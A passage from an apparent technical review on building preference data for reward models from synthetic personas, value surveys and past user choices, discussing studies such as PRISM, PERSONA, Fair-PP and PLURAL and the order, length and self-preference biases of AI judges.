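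On this account, synthetic annotators can provide evidence about what a population prefers, but they cannot have its authority because personas are not members of the public. A developer can get closer to that authority by having a representative group choose written principles for a model to apply. Coyne also warns against advertising a process as the judgement of independent people when the developer still controls it. Describing synthetic data as "what the public wants" would risk doing this if the developer chose the population, the attributes and the shares.

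### Matching prompts to people

Different people ask different questions, so the target distribution has to cover prompts as well as people. Suppose nurses are 10% of a chatbot's users but ask 60% of its questions about drug interactions. On these questions, nurses prefer a short answer with probability 0.9, and other users with probability 0.2. The short answer would win 27% of comparisons if all users judged these questions equally often, but 62% if the person who asked each question judged it.

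A developer can pair each group with the topics it raises, or pair prompts with people at random. The first method gives 62%, which is the right figure for a chatbot that has no information about who is asking. But the reward model may learn that drug questions should get short answers, when that preference comes from nurses. It would then serve patients badly even if its input identified them as patients. Random pairing gives separate rates for nurses and other users on the same questions, which the developer can combine or keep separate.

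In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat this as confounding, as in medical research when healthier patients are the ones who choose a treatment. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with artificial labels added by Siththaranjan and colleagues so that every pair was judged for both aims. They built six training sets that varied in how often a prompt came from the part of the data that matched the labeller's aim. When the match was perfect, reward models did well on new matching cases but chose correctly in just under 55% of mismatched ones, even though they were given the aim to apply. Accuracy on mismatched cases rose with their share of the training data. Changing the reward model's design also helped, but could not make up for having no mismatched examples.

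PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, shows how closely topics and people are linked. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and joined through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the team set up 33 country-specific studies and balanced them across regions. The participants still skewed white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

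Each PRISM participant completed a survey about their background and values, and then had about six conversations. Two were on any subject, two on something important to the participant, and two on something that people in their community disagree about. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a participant's profile.

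Some groups favoured particular topics. Women and non-binary participants brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Across 22 topics, 11% of the links between identity and topic were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. But the groups also asked about many of the same things. Of the small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% came from at least as diverse a mix of participants as random sampling would have produced. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when the question was the same.

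Model rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in those where participants could choose any subject, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A region's preference for one model could therefore partly reflect what people there asked about. PRISM's instructions also steered participants towards values and controversy, so its mix of topics doesn't represent what people usually ask a chatbot.

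Using a fixed set of prompts keeps differences in topic from being mistaken for differences between people. Ali and colleagues drew every participant's material from the same 1,761 prompt-response pairs, all on gender-related subjects, so different topics could not explain the differences between men and women. The drawback is that people judge responses to questions they might never ask. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their survey might have used other criteria for their own prompts.

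Failing to separate group from topic can also mislead an evaluation. *DOCKET* (2026) compares model-written comments on proposed US regulations with public comments. An earlier version measured how often the models' points matched those of each group, relative to that group's share of all comments. Labour unions appeared heavily over-represented, but 46% of their points concerned aviation rules, in proposals that other groups rarely commented on. When the researchers randomly shuffled the group labels within each proposal, labour still came out at 2.75 times its expected share, which showed that the measure was reflecting the topic.

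Synthetic annotators make the random design affordable. If 1,000 of them each judge one response pair for each of 1,000 prompts, they produce a million judgements, far more than most developers could afford to buy from people. The developer can then weight each combination of person and prompt by how often it occurs in use. The developer still has to get those frequencies from real users, through logs or by asking them what they would want from the chatbot. Model-written prompts are a poor guide to these frequencies. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had a model write prompts whose responses many people would judge, but told it to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive subjects. The annotators' own prompts had to cover such topics.

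### Why both responses must not agree

Preference labels can show a disagreement between users only if the two responses differ on the point they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", where some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, the religious users' choice reflects wording or length, and the data don't show what they wanted. Changing each group's share of the target population doesn't help, because if every group prefers the first reply 70% of the time, so does any mixture of the groups.

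To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Half the Indian participants saw them in English, and everyone else saw them in their own language. They chose among four replies. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, and the researchers selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

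Most of the prompts used two dimensions of values that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family ties and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, the environment and a say in public decisions. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged the scores for each participant. In all five countries the scores centred on the balanced position, but on both dimensions many people fell clearly to one side or the other.

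The researchers then had 21 models from several companies, all from early 2025 or before, answer each of the same prompts 20 times. An AI judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. When tested on replies with known values, the judge was right 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

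Many people liked the default reply, which the 41% figure does not reflect. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, where random choice would give 25%. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually shared its values with one of the other replies. So the survey is good evidence that people differ in which values they prefer when replies express them clearly, but weaker evidence that most people are unhappy with what models normally write.

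### Sampling responses that differ

Developers usually produce candidate responses by sampling several times from one model, or once from each of several models. The temperature setting controls how random each word choice is. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not reliably produce a wider range of values, because different words can express the same outlook. Averaged over the models, 15% of sets of four responses sampled at a temperature of 1 contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values.

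Sampling more responses is an inefficient way to solve this problem. If each response independently has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four has about a 15% chance of containing at least one traditional response. A developer would need 23 responses per prompt to raise that chance to 60%.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this with a single instruction, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes all four in one go, so each can differ from those before it. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

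They also tested whether the extra variety helps training. They built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts, differing only in the responses. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge picked the response that best expressed it. They then trained models on these choices and had the same judge compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model's answer better expressed the value it was trained on. The model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained first on the chosen responses and then with DPO. A result of 50% means no change.

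| Value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model with the new instruction thus did better than 21 models without it. The other training methods mostly showed the same pattern. One exception was placing ten chosen responses in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it, which for survival values gave 43% with negatively correlated samples and 49% with responses from the 21 models.

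Because the same judge supplied the labels and the scores, the experiment measures how well a model can learn that judge's preferences. This is a fair test of the responses, since a training method that can't learn one consistent judge's preferences from them is unlikely to learn a varied population's. But it doesn't show that people who hold traditional values would like the trained model. Zhang and colleagues also consider their evidence for the remedy weaker than their evidence of the problem, since they measured the remedy's benefits only on these two dimensions.

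They later used the method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. Each conversation starts with three negatively correlated responses and one default response. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how opinions divide on the same responses. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which can reveal whether they were responding to the intended difference or something else.

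### Choosing which differences to include

An instruction to represent "diverse values" leaves the choice of differences to the model. For nurses, the important differences may be in how much an answer hedges or whether it cites a guideline, rather than in anything a value survey measures. Before their main study, Zhang and colleagues had roughly 200 people in each country judge sample replies and write the replies they would prefer, then sorted the written replies by the values they expressed. *CALMA* (2025) describes a more open process, in which community members work out, through discussion, the dimensions for judging responses, and reports a trial with two populations. Either approach can reveal a difference the developer had not thought of, and a model can then write response pairs that express it.

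Qualities should also vary independently across the pairs. If every traditional reply is also longer, a reward model cannot separate a preference for tradition from a preference for length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem using UltraFeedback prompts and responses, with an artificial preference that depended on truthfulness and instruction-following. They tested reward models on pairs where one quality tended to rise as the other fell. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. The correlation across UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. A developer can reduce such correlations by asking for replies that vary one quality at a time, such as a short and a long version of both the religious and the secular condolence.

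Too much contrast between responses can make the data less useful. Shirali and colleagues showed that a response's rank in pooled data depends on which other responses it is compared with, so filling a dataset with unusual replies can change which response ranks first. Extreme replies can also be so unlike the model's normal output that the comparisons are little help in judging the answers users will receive. Including the model's default reply, as Community Alignment does at the start of each conversation, keeps part of the data close to those answers. It also lets annotators choose the default reply over all the alternatives, as happened in most choices in the American survey.

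## How does a model judge on behalf of a described person?

A developer who has prompts and response pairs still needs to know which response in each pair a member of the target population would choose. The persona method gets this choice from an AI judge whose prompt includes a description of such a person. The method requires no training or recruitment, so a developer can set it up in an afternoon. It is harder to tell whether the labels reflect the person described or only the judge's own tendencies.

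### From a profile to a label

To label preference data for a nurses' chatbot, the developer first writes a profile, for example of a 34-year-old hospital nurse with ten years' experience who looks things up on her phone during shifts. The judge model's prompt contains this profile, an instruction to choose as she would, a user's request, and two responses marked A and B. The model replies with a letter, or the developer turns the probabilities it assigns to the two letters into a soft label, as Bai and colleagues did using written principles instead of a profile. The developer saves the label with a code for the persona and repeats the process for every persona and pair.

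In *Drift* (2025), GPT-4-turbo scores each answer under a persona, and the scores decide which answer is preferred. *FSPO* (2025) instead adds a description of the user to a widely used prompt for comparing responses.

### PERSONA's profiles and prompts

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONA*, applied the idea to a synthetic population modelled on the US population. They sampled attributes from the American Community Survey's microdata, filled in missing ones by fixed procedures, and had GPT-4 reject inconsistent profiles, such as a child with a very high income, which removed about 8.5% of the profiles. They then added scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using the probabilities from a standard questionnaire, and drew quirks and mannerisms from a hand-compiled list. GPT-4 wrote the open-ended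 parts, such as lifestyle.

The result was 1,586 personas, each described by up to 33 attributes. One is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who votes Democrat, has an income of $178,900, enjoys gardening and gestures as she talks. Another, a ten-year-old girl too young to have political views, belongs in a sample of residents but probably not in one of chatbot users.

Castricato and colleagues took their prompts from PRISM, keeping only questions of at least five words that GPT-4 classified as controversial. This left 3,868 of 8,011 prompts. They assigned prompts to personas at random to separate the effects of topic and persona. Each persona received 200 prompts with one response pair each, for a total of 317,200 pairs. Half were used for training and half for testing.

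### A preference that is assumed

PERSONA assigns its preference labels by a fixed rule, without a judge. GPT-4 first answered each prompt without seeing the profile. Then, given the profile, it criticised its answer from that person's point of view and rewrote it. The rewrite is always labelled as preferred. As a check, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 play the persona and compare the two responses, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. If that rate holds throughout the dataset, GPT-4 in this role would disagree with about 12,700 of the labels. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) describes 10,000 training pairs that rest on the same assumption, with answers written for a persona marked as chosen and answers written without it marked as rejected.

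Rewriting ensures that the two responses differ in a way meant to matter to the persona, which ordinary sampling often fails to do. But it also means that no persona can prefer the standard answer, as real people often do. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, Americans preferred the standard answer in most of their choices, although the alternatives were not tailored to them individually.

The rewrite instructions create another problem. For every persona, the critique prompt included the sentence "The demographic prefers short answers", and the revision prompt required fewer tokens than the original. If GPT-4 complied, a reward model could match nearly every label by always choosing the shorter response, without learning anything about the personas. The 96% figure cannot rule this out, because a judge that favors concise answers would also pick the rewrites. It would be more informative to show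 the same pairs to a judge with a very different persona, or with none. If the rewrite still won 96% of the time, the preference would not depend on the persona.

### People imitating personas

To compare models with people, Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 participants through Prolific and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant answered ten questions as their persona would, and the researchers took the majority answer of three of the four. They measured agreement between models and people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Most of GPT-4's values were between 0.6 and 0.8, which is usually considered substantial agreement. The paper gives contradictory descriptions of how GPT-4 compares with three other models, so its ranking of the models is not usable.

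Participants were told that the person "may or may not actually exist" and that they should not answer from their own preferences. Agreement therefore shows that people and models interpret a profile in much the same way. A shared stereotype raises kappa as much as an accurate judgment would. If both assume that a retired woman who gardens would like a warm, chatty answer, they will agree even if most such women would prefer a table of figures. Measuring agreement can reveal a vague profile or a judge that ignores the profile, but only tests with real members of a group can show whether they would make the same choices.

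*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a similar check for judges of programming help. Six graduate students compared answers on behalf of a beginner or an advanced user, with 12 comparisons each. Imitating the user is easier here, since every advanced programmer was once a beginner.

### How much to put in a profile

Adding model-written detail to a profile can make the simulated answers less accurate. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* compares profiles that contain only census attributes with profiles that a model extended, either by filling in a template, as in PERSONA, or by writing freely. The researchers generated about a million personas with six open models. In one simulation of the 2024 American presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and cast the votes. The census-only profiles came closest to the real result. As the share of model-written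 text grew, the votes moved to the left, until the free-form personas gave every state to the Democrats. Personas with more model-written text were also more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*, though there were no real answers to compare these choices with.

Models also fill gaps in odd ways when they are given little information about a person. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models received only the answers to a personality test and had to invent the rest of each person. GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary. It is safer to take each attribute from data and leave out whatever the data does not cover.

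Even an accurate attribute can affect choices it has nothing to do with. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. Changing only the user's attitude to risk changed the colour chosen. The researchers also built 477 test cases in which one attribute should have had no effect on the choice, and counted those where it shifted the choice probabilities by more than 15 percentage points. Across five open models, at most 3.6% of cases exceeded this threshold when the profile stated a relevant preference, such as a liking for muted colours, but between 37.7% and 76.3% did when it stated that the user had no preference.

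A developer therefore can't solve the problem by stating that the nurse has no particular view on tone or layout. The judge may still infer one from her age or job. Castricato and colleagues measured this kind of influence by adding one attribute to a short profile and calculating how much the judgements changed, and found that no single attribute dominated. Ren and colleagues' results suggest running this test separately for each kind of choice, since an attribute that should influence investment advice may be irrelevant to the choice of a colour.

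### One persona per segment

*Fair-PP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only seven personas, each described in a paragraph. They come from *Britain's Choice*, a 2020 study by the research group More in Common and the pollster YouGov that sorts the British public into segments by values. The "Disengaged Battlers", for example, struggle to get by and have often given up on the system, while the "Backbone Conservatives" are prosperous, nostalgic and negative about immigration. Zhou and colleagues meant to remove references to Britain so that the personas would apply anywhere, but the published prompts still mention Labour, the Conservative Party and the monarchy.

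Each question combines a social group, such as war refugees, with a topic in social equity, such as sick pay, and one of five value conflicts, such as whether to reward achievement or equalize outcomes. A template produced 28,420 questions, and GPT-4o turned a sample of them into short stories about fictional people, which added 5,669 more. GPT-4o-mini then answered all 34,089 questions as each of the seven personas, choosing either viewpoint or "N/A" each time, which produced 238,623 records.

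These records are preferences between viewpoints, not between chatbot responses. Someone who thinks sick pay should depend on past work may still dislike a chatbot that lectures them about it. Zhou and colleagues did not validate the answers with people from the segments, which they name as a limitation. They use the records for training and give extra weight to questions where a persona's answers are distinctive.

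Using one persona per segment takes little compute and makes comparison easy, because every persona answers every question. On about 22,800 questions, the "Disengaged Traditionalists" persona gave the same answer as all six others on 27% and an answer that no other persona gave on 14%. But a single persona cannot show disagreement within its segment. If 70% of a segment prefers a short reply, a hard label from its persona will pick either the short reply or the long one, and a soft label would match the 70% only by chance.

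If a model judges on behalf of a hundred individual profiles from the same segment, its answers could split 70 to 30, provided that the profiles include whatever makes the segment's members disagree. Otherwise it will give nearly the same answer for every profile. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *PERSONAJUDGE* that persona descriptions can be too sparse to predict preferences on a specific task. They got better predictions by using real evaluators' past judgements and reasons.

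Estimating what share of a population would prefer one response to another requires different personas to judge the same pair. In PERSONA, each training prompt has pairs from about 79 personas on average, but each pair contains a rewrite made for one of them, so the dataset cannot show how those 79 would divide between two given responses. A developer can estimate this share by fixing the response pairs first and then showing each pair to many personas.

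### Order

Some of a judge's faults persist whatever profile it receives. The best documented is order bias, a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges every pair of responses in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from one half. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Asking a judge the same question again does not expose this bias, since two of the judges gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs and still had a bias of more than 10 points.

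The direction of position bias can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind Fair-PP's answers, favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it changed its verdict with the order on 329 pairs, and on 273 of them it chose whichever response came second. In Fair-PP, options A and B stand for opposite sides of a value conflict, so a model that leans towards A would make every persona look more devoted to merit and competition.

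Models prompted with a persona still show order bias. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer options moved their average survey answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because of the small underlying model rather than the personas. Order bias also makes personas look more alike. Suppose two personas should choose the shorter response 80% and 50% of the time, but position decides half of the judge's verdicts. If the order is random, the observed rates are 65% and 50%, so the difference between the personas shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15.

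The usual control is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. To see what this does, let *d* be the judge's real score gap in favour of response X, and *b* its bias towards whatever comes first. The probability of choosing X is then

$$P_{\text{X first}} = \sigma(d + b), \qquad P_{\text{X second}} = \sigma(d - b)$$

With *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 1, the probability of choosing X is 0.80 when X is first and 0.35 when it is second. Their average is 0.58, close to the unbiased value of 0.60 but slightly nearer to one half. Averaging the log-odds, 1.4 and −0.6, gives exactly 0.4, which corresponds to 0.60. Both calculations need probabilities. If the judge returns only letters, it will probably choose whichever response is first, leaving the developer with a tie.

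Such ties can be very common. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four older open model families reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Flipping a coin would give 50%. Swapping cancels the bias in these pairs but also discards any real preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the reversal rate for four judges ranged from 24% to 53% when they had to pick a winner. Randomizing the order takes half as many judgments as swapping and removes the overall bias, but each label still depends on the order used for that pair. A developer with a fixed budget may do better to choose a judge with little order bias.

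### Length and familiar style

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. For overall quality, judges and annotators favoured the longer response almost equally when the two were of similar length, but when one was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it by 9.1 points more than the annotators did. Norman and colleagues gave 21 judges a single set of instructions and found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of them. Length bias seems to depend on the instructions and the material, so a developer has to measure it on the judge's actual prompt.

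For a target population, the correction should match the judge's preference for answer length to the group's. Removing the effect of length entirely would also erase the group's real preference. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model with separate terms for how each judge responds to the order of answers, their length, and whether they come from its own model family. Such a model can estimate the effect of length, but only human choices can show how much of it to keep.

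Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. This is difficult to measure, because a judge that often picks its own model's answers may do so because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge, testing, for example, whether Yi's answers got more support from a Yi judge than from the other three judges. All four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because of the quality of their answers. No judge saw its own answers, only those of another model from the same family. Much of the effect was associated with familiarity, as judges assigned higher probabilities to the wording of related models.

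Hiding the names of the models does little to reduce a judge's preference for its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names made the effect slightly smaller. Newer judges may have less of this bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference among ten recent judges, after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that could barely tell good work from bad.

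When both responses come from the same model, the judge's bias cannot favour one model over another. PERSONA takes both from GPT-4, although using GPT-4 to evaluate them as well has other risks. If the responses come from different models, the developer can use a judge unrelated to any of them, or a panel with equal numbers of judges from each model family.

### Several judges for one persona

Combining judges should help when they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when one of their five best judges was wrong, another was also wrong on 69% of the same comparisons. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that differed from the human annotator's.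 The majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge, and adding weaker judges made it even worse.

A judge's verdicts need checking even when it explains them. In the same study, people who read the explanations for wrong verdicts could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of them and the correct verdict from only 2%. An explanation that cites the nurse's long shifts may likewise be coherent but support the wrong verdict.

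A developer who uses several models as judges should combine their judgments only within one persona. For example, the developer can combine three models' judgments of what a nurse would choose into one label. Merging that label with a student's and a pensioner's would again produce a label for the average user.

The developer can also learn how much each judge should count. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten judges without personas, each scoring one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or conciseness. Separately, a language model scored the same 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback as one of 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The researchers then trained small models to predict the persona's score from the ten judges' scores. One of these, a generalized additive model, gives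 each judge its own curve and adds up the results:

$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_{10}) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j(x_j)$$

Here *x_j* is judge *j*'s score and *s_j* is the curve learned for that judge. A curve can level off, for example if extra conciseness stops mattering beyond some point. The table shows how much of the variation in persona scores each method explained, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

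| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Simple average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

Most of the gain over a single judge came from using all ten judges, and learning how to combine them added less. The additive model predicted the average of all 14 personas better, at 0.695, so choosing a method by its accuracy alone can mislead. This is partly because each answer's score came from a randomly chosen persona, and the combined model had no information about which one. When Sprejer and colleagues trained a separate model for each persona, the results ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

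A separate model for each persona is more useful for a target population, because the child's model can reward clarity while the professor's rewards depth. But a language model playing the personas produced all of these scores, as Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge. The method can learn how a language model imagines a child's preferences, but it would need ratings from children to learn about their actual preferences.

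## How can survey answers and past choices anchor the judgements?

A developer can label preference pairs using data from real people instead of invented ones. Value surveys record what people think is right, and comparison logs record which responses people picked. These records rarely cover the prompts and responses the developer wants to label, so a language model still has to extend them to new cases. Methods for doing this differ in how much of each judgement comes from a real person and how much comes from the model.

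### From survey answers to preference pairs

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds a preference dataset from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the 2017–2022 rounds of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The survey contains the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, who were interviewed face to face. Each national sample is representative of the country's population and typically includes at least 1,200 people.

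Many survey answers are little help in deciding what a chatbot should recommend, because they describe the world (the country's elections are rigged) or report a habit (attending a mosque every week). Agarwal and colleagues wanted only beliefs about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, a category they took from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. They first regrouped the questions that interviewers had asked as a set, such as those on which qualities children should learn, which gave 59 groups. Two coders classified the groups independently and agreed on about 80% of them. The researchers kept the 35 groups that either coder had put in the wanted category and added six more after a review.

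They then selected 20 countries from different cultural regions and drew 100 respondents from each, following the national shares of every combination of sex, four age bands and three education levels. In simulations, 100 people were enough to keep the mismatch with these shares below 5% in 99% of draws. But with only 100 people, the share holding a given opinion can still easily be off by 5 percentage points.

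A language model turned the answers into preference data in two stages. In the first, it received one respondent's demographic profile, one group of questions and the respondent's answers, and wrote five triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. It was told to imagine specific situations in which this person might ask for advice, and to make both responses take sides. The responses were terse, so in the second stage a model was prompted to expand each one into a full answer that kept the same position. Agarwal and colleagues switched at random between GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 to limit the influence of any one model, and generated everything in English. They report a total of about 500,000 triplets, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five triplets per group would make 410,000.

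One respondent is a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The survey covers forms of political action, including unofficial strikes. In one of her triplets, a factory worker writes that there have been two accidents this month and some coworkers want to strike unofficially for better safety, but the worker could be fired for joining them. The preferred response advises against joining and recommends reporting the dangers to the company or a safety agency. The dispreferred response argues that an employer can't fire everyone and that the worker should help organize the strike. The label implies that the woman herself would not join an unofficial strike.

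Her survey answers determine which response is preferred, but the model invented the factory, the accidents and both arguments. The preference label also depends on the assumption that someone who would not strike wants a chatbot to talk other people out of striking. She might prefer an answer that sets out the risks on both sides, but the data can't record this because neither response is neutral. The process also shows in the text, because the preferred response mentions "the position you've shared" although the worker has not shared one.

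Agarwal and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen triplets and judged that 98% agreed with the direction of the respondent's answers. The mistakes they noticed were mostly in the setting, such as Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

### How much of the survey survives

To test whether the triplets still carried the respondents' values, the researchers tried to predict each respondent's country from them. They used 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A simple classifier given the original survey answers was right 89.4% of the time. For the synthetic data, the researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtracted the dispreferred response's embedding from the preferred one's and averaged the differences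 for each respondent. Given these averages, the classifier was right 78.0% of the time. In the synthetic data, respondents from the same country also differed from one another about as much as they had in the survey.

The 78.0% may overstate how much the survey answers contribute. The profile given to the generating model included the respondent's country, so part of the signal could come from the model's assumptions about what Brazilians or Japanese people want. Agarwal and colleagues could measure this by generating triplets from a Brazilian profile combined with a Japanese respondent's answers and checking which country the classifier picks.

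They next used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They evaluated the copies against GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers that scores 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much a society rewards performance or accepts hierarchy. Each model responded to 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini rated each response from 1 to 7. Training reduced the average distance from the country's real scores by 15.7% for Japan, the smallest reduction, to 27.7% for India, the largest, but the trained models remained much more alike than the countries are. Naming the country in the prompt without any training reduced the distance by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be due to chance.

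GLOBE used different questions and different people from the values survey, so the models can't have done well just by memorizing survey items. But the managers it surveyed are not a cross-section of their countries, and the scores depend on an AI judge. Averaged over the five countries, the distance shrank on seven of the nine dimensions, but it grew on humane orientation and hardly changed on gender egalitarianism, even though the data includes arguments for unequal rights to jobs wherever respondents had favoured them.

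To test how much this depends on having real answers, Agarwal and colleagues ran the same two-stage process for India on personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of model-written descriptions of people. They generated about 5,000 training examples from the roughly 1,300 personas that mention India, then compared these examples with an equal number from the survey.

| Training data for India | Average distance from GLOBE scores | Reduction |
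|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| Personas only, 5,000 examples | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| Survey answers, 5,000 examples | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| Survey answers, all examples | 0.943 | 27.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that real answers add something a persona lacks, but it covers only one country and one small model. The two sources also differ in sampling, because the survey respondents are a representative sample, whereas the personas were selected for containing the word "India".

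People from three of the countries also judged whether a trained model's response or the original model's was more typical of the values commonly held in their country. They chose the trained model's response with a probability of 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. In Brazil the probability was 0.58, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. A second comparison was between the survey-based model and one trained on Community Alignment, the dataset of human choices by Zhang and colleagues. People chose the survey-based model's response with a probability of 0.62 in India but only 0.52 in Brazil.

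The 0.66 figure probably overstates the difference users would notice, because the researchers used the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores were furthest apart. Evaluators may also not want what is typical of their country. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony, but that they cared more about individual expression. The evaluators were also mostly young men. Of the 68 in India, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

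### Inferring a persona from past choices

Comparison logs are closer to what a reward model has to predict, because each user has already chosen between two chatbot responses. But a log doesn't record why the user made that choice. If someone picks a short answer with a joke over a long one without a joke, the reason could be the length, the joke or the content. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the reasons and write them down as a persona. The method works on one user at a time, often with only 5 to 15 comparisons.

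It begins by showing a language model one of the user's past prompts with both responses. The model guesses which response the user chose and explains its guess, and the method discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It does this for ten random selections of the user's comparisons, then keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict some of the user's other choices, which were held back for this purpose. The model writes a persona from these explanations. The method then selects a few past comparisons as examples, again by trying ten selections on the held-back choices. The judge's prompt for this user contains the persona and the examples.

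Checking explanations against other choices rules out those that sound convincing but don't predict anything. With so few choices to check against, though, some of these explanations will pass by luck.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 people from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. They included only people with at least five comparisons, and only comparisons on which five AI judges strongly disagreed, which made the test hard for every method. The table shows how often different versions of Llama 3.3 70B predicted the user's choice; guessing would be right 50% of the time. The margins of error for the judges are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and just over 1 point for PRISM.

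| What the model had to go on | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | 53.9% |
| Inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Inferred persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Training on many other users' choices | 71.5% | 63.5% |

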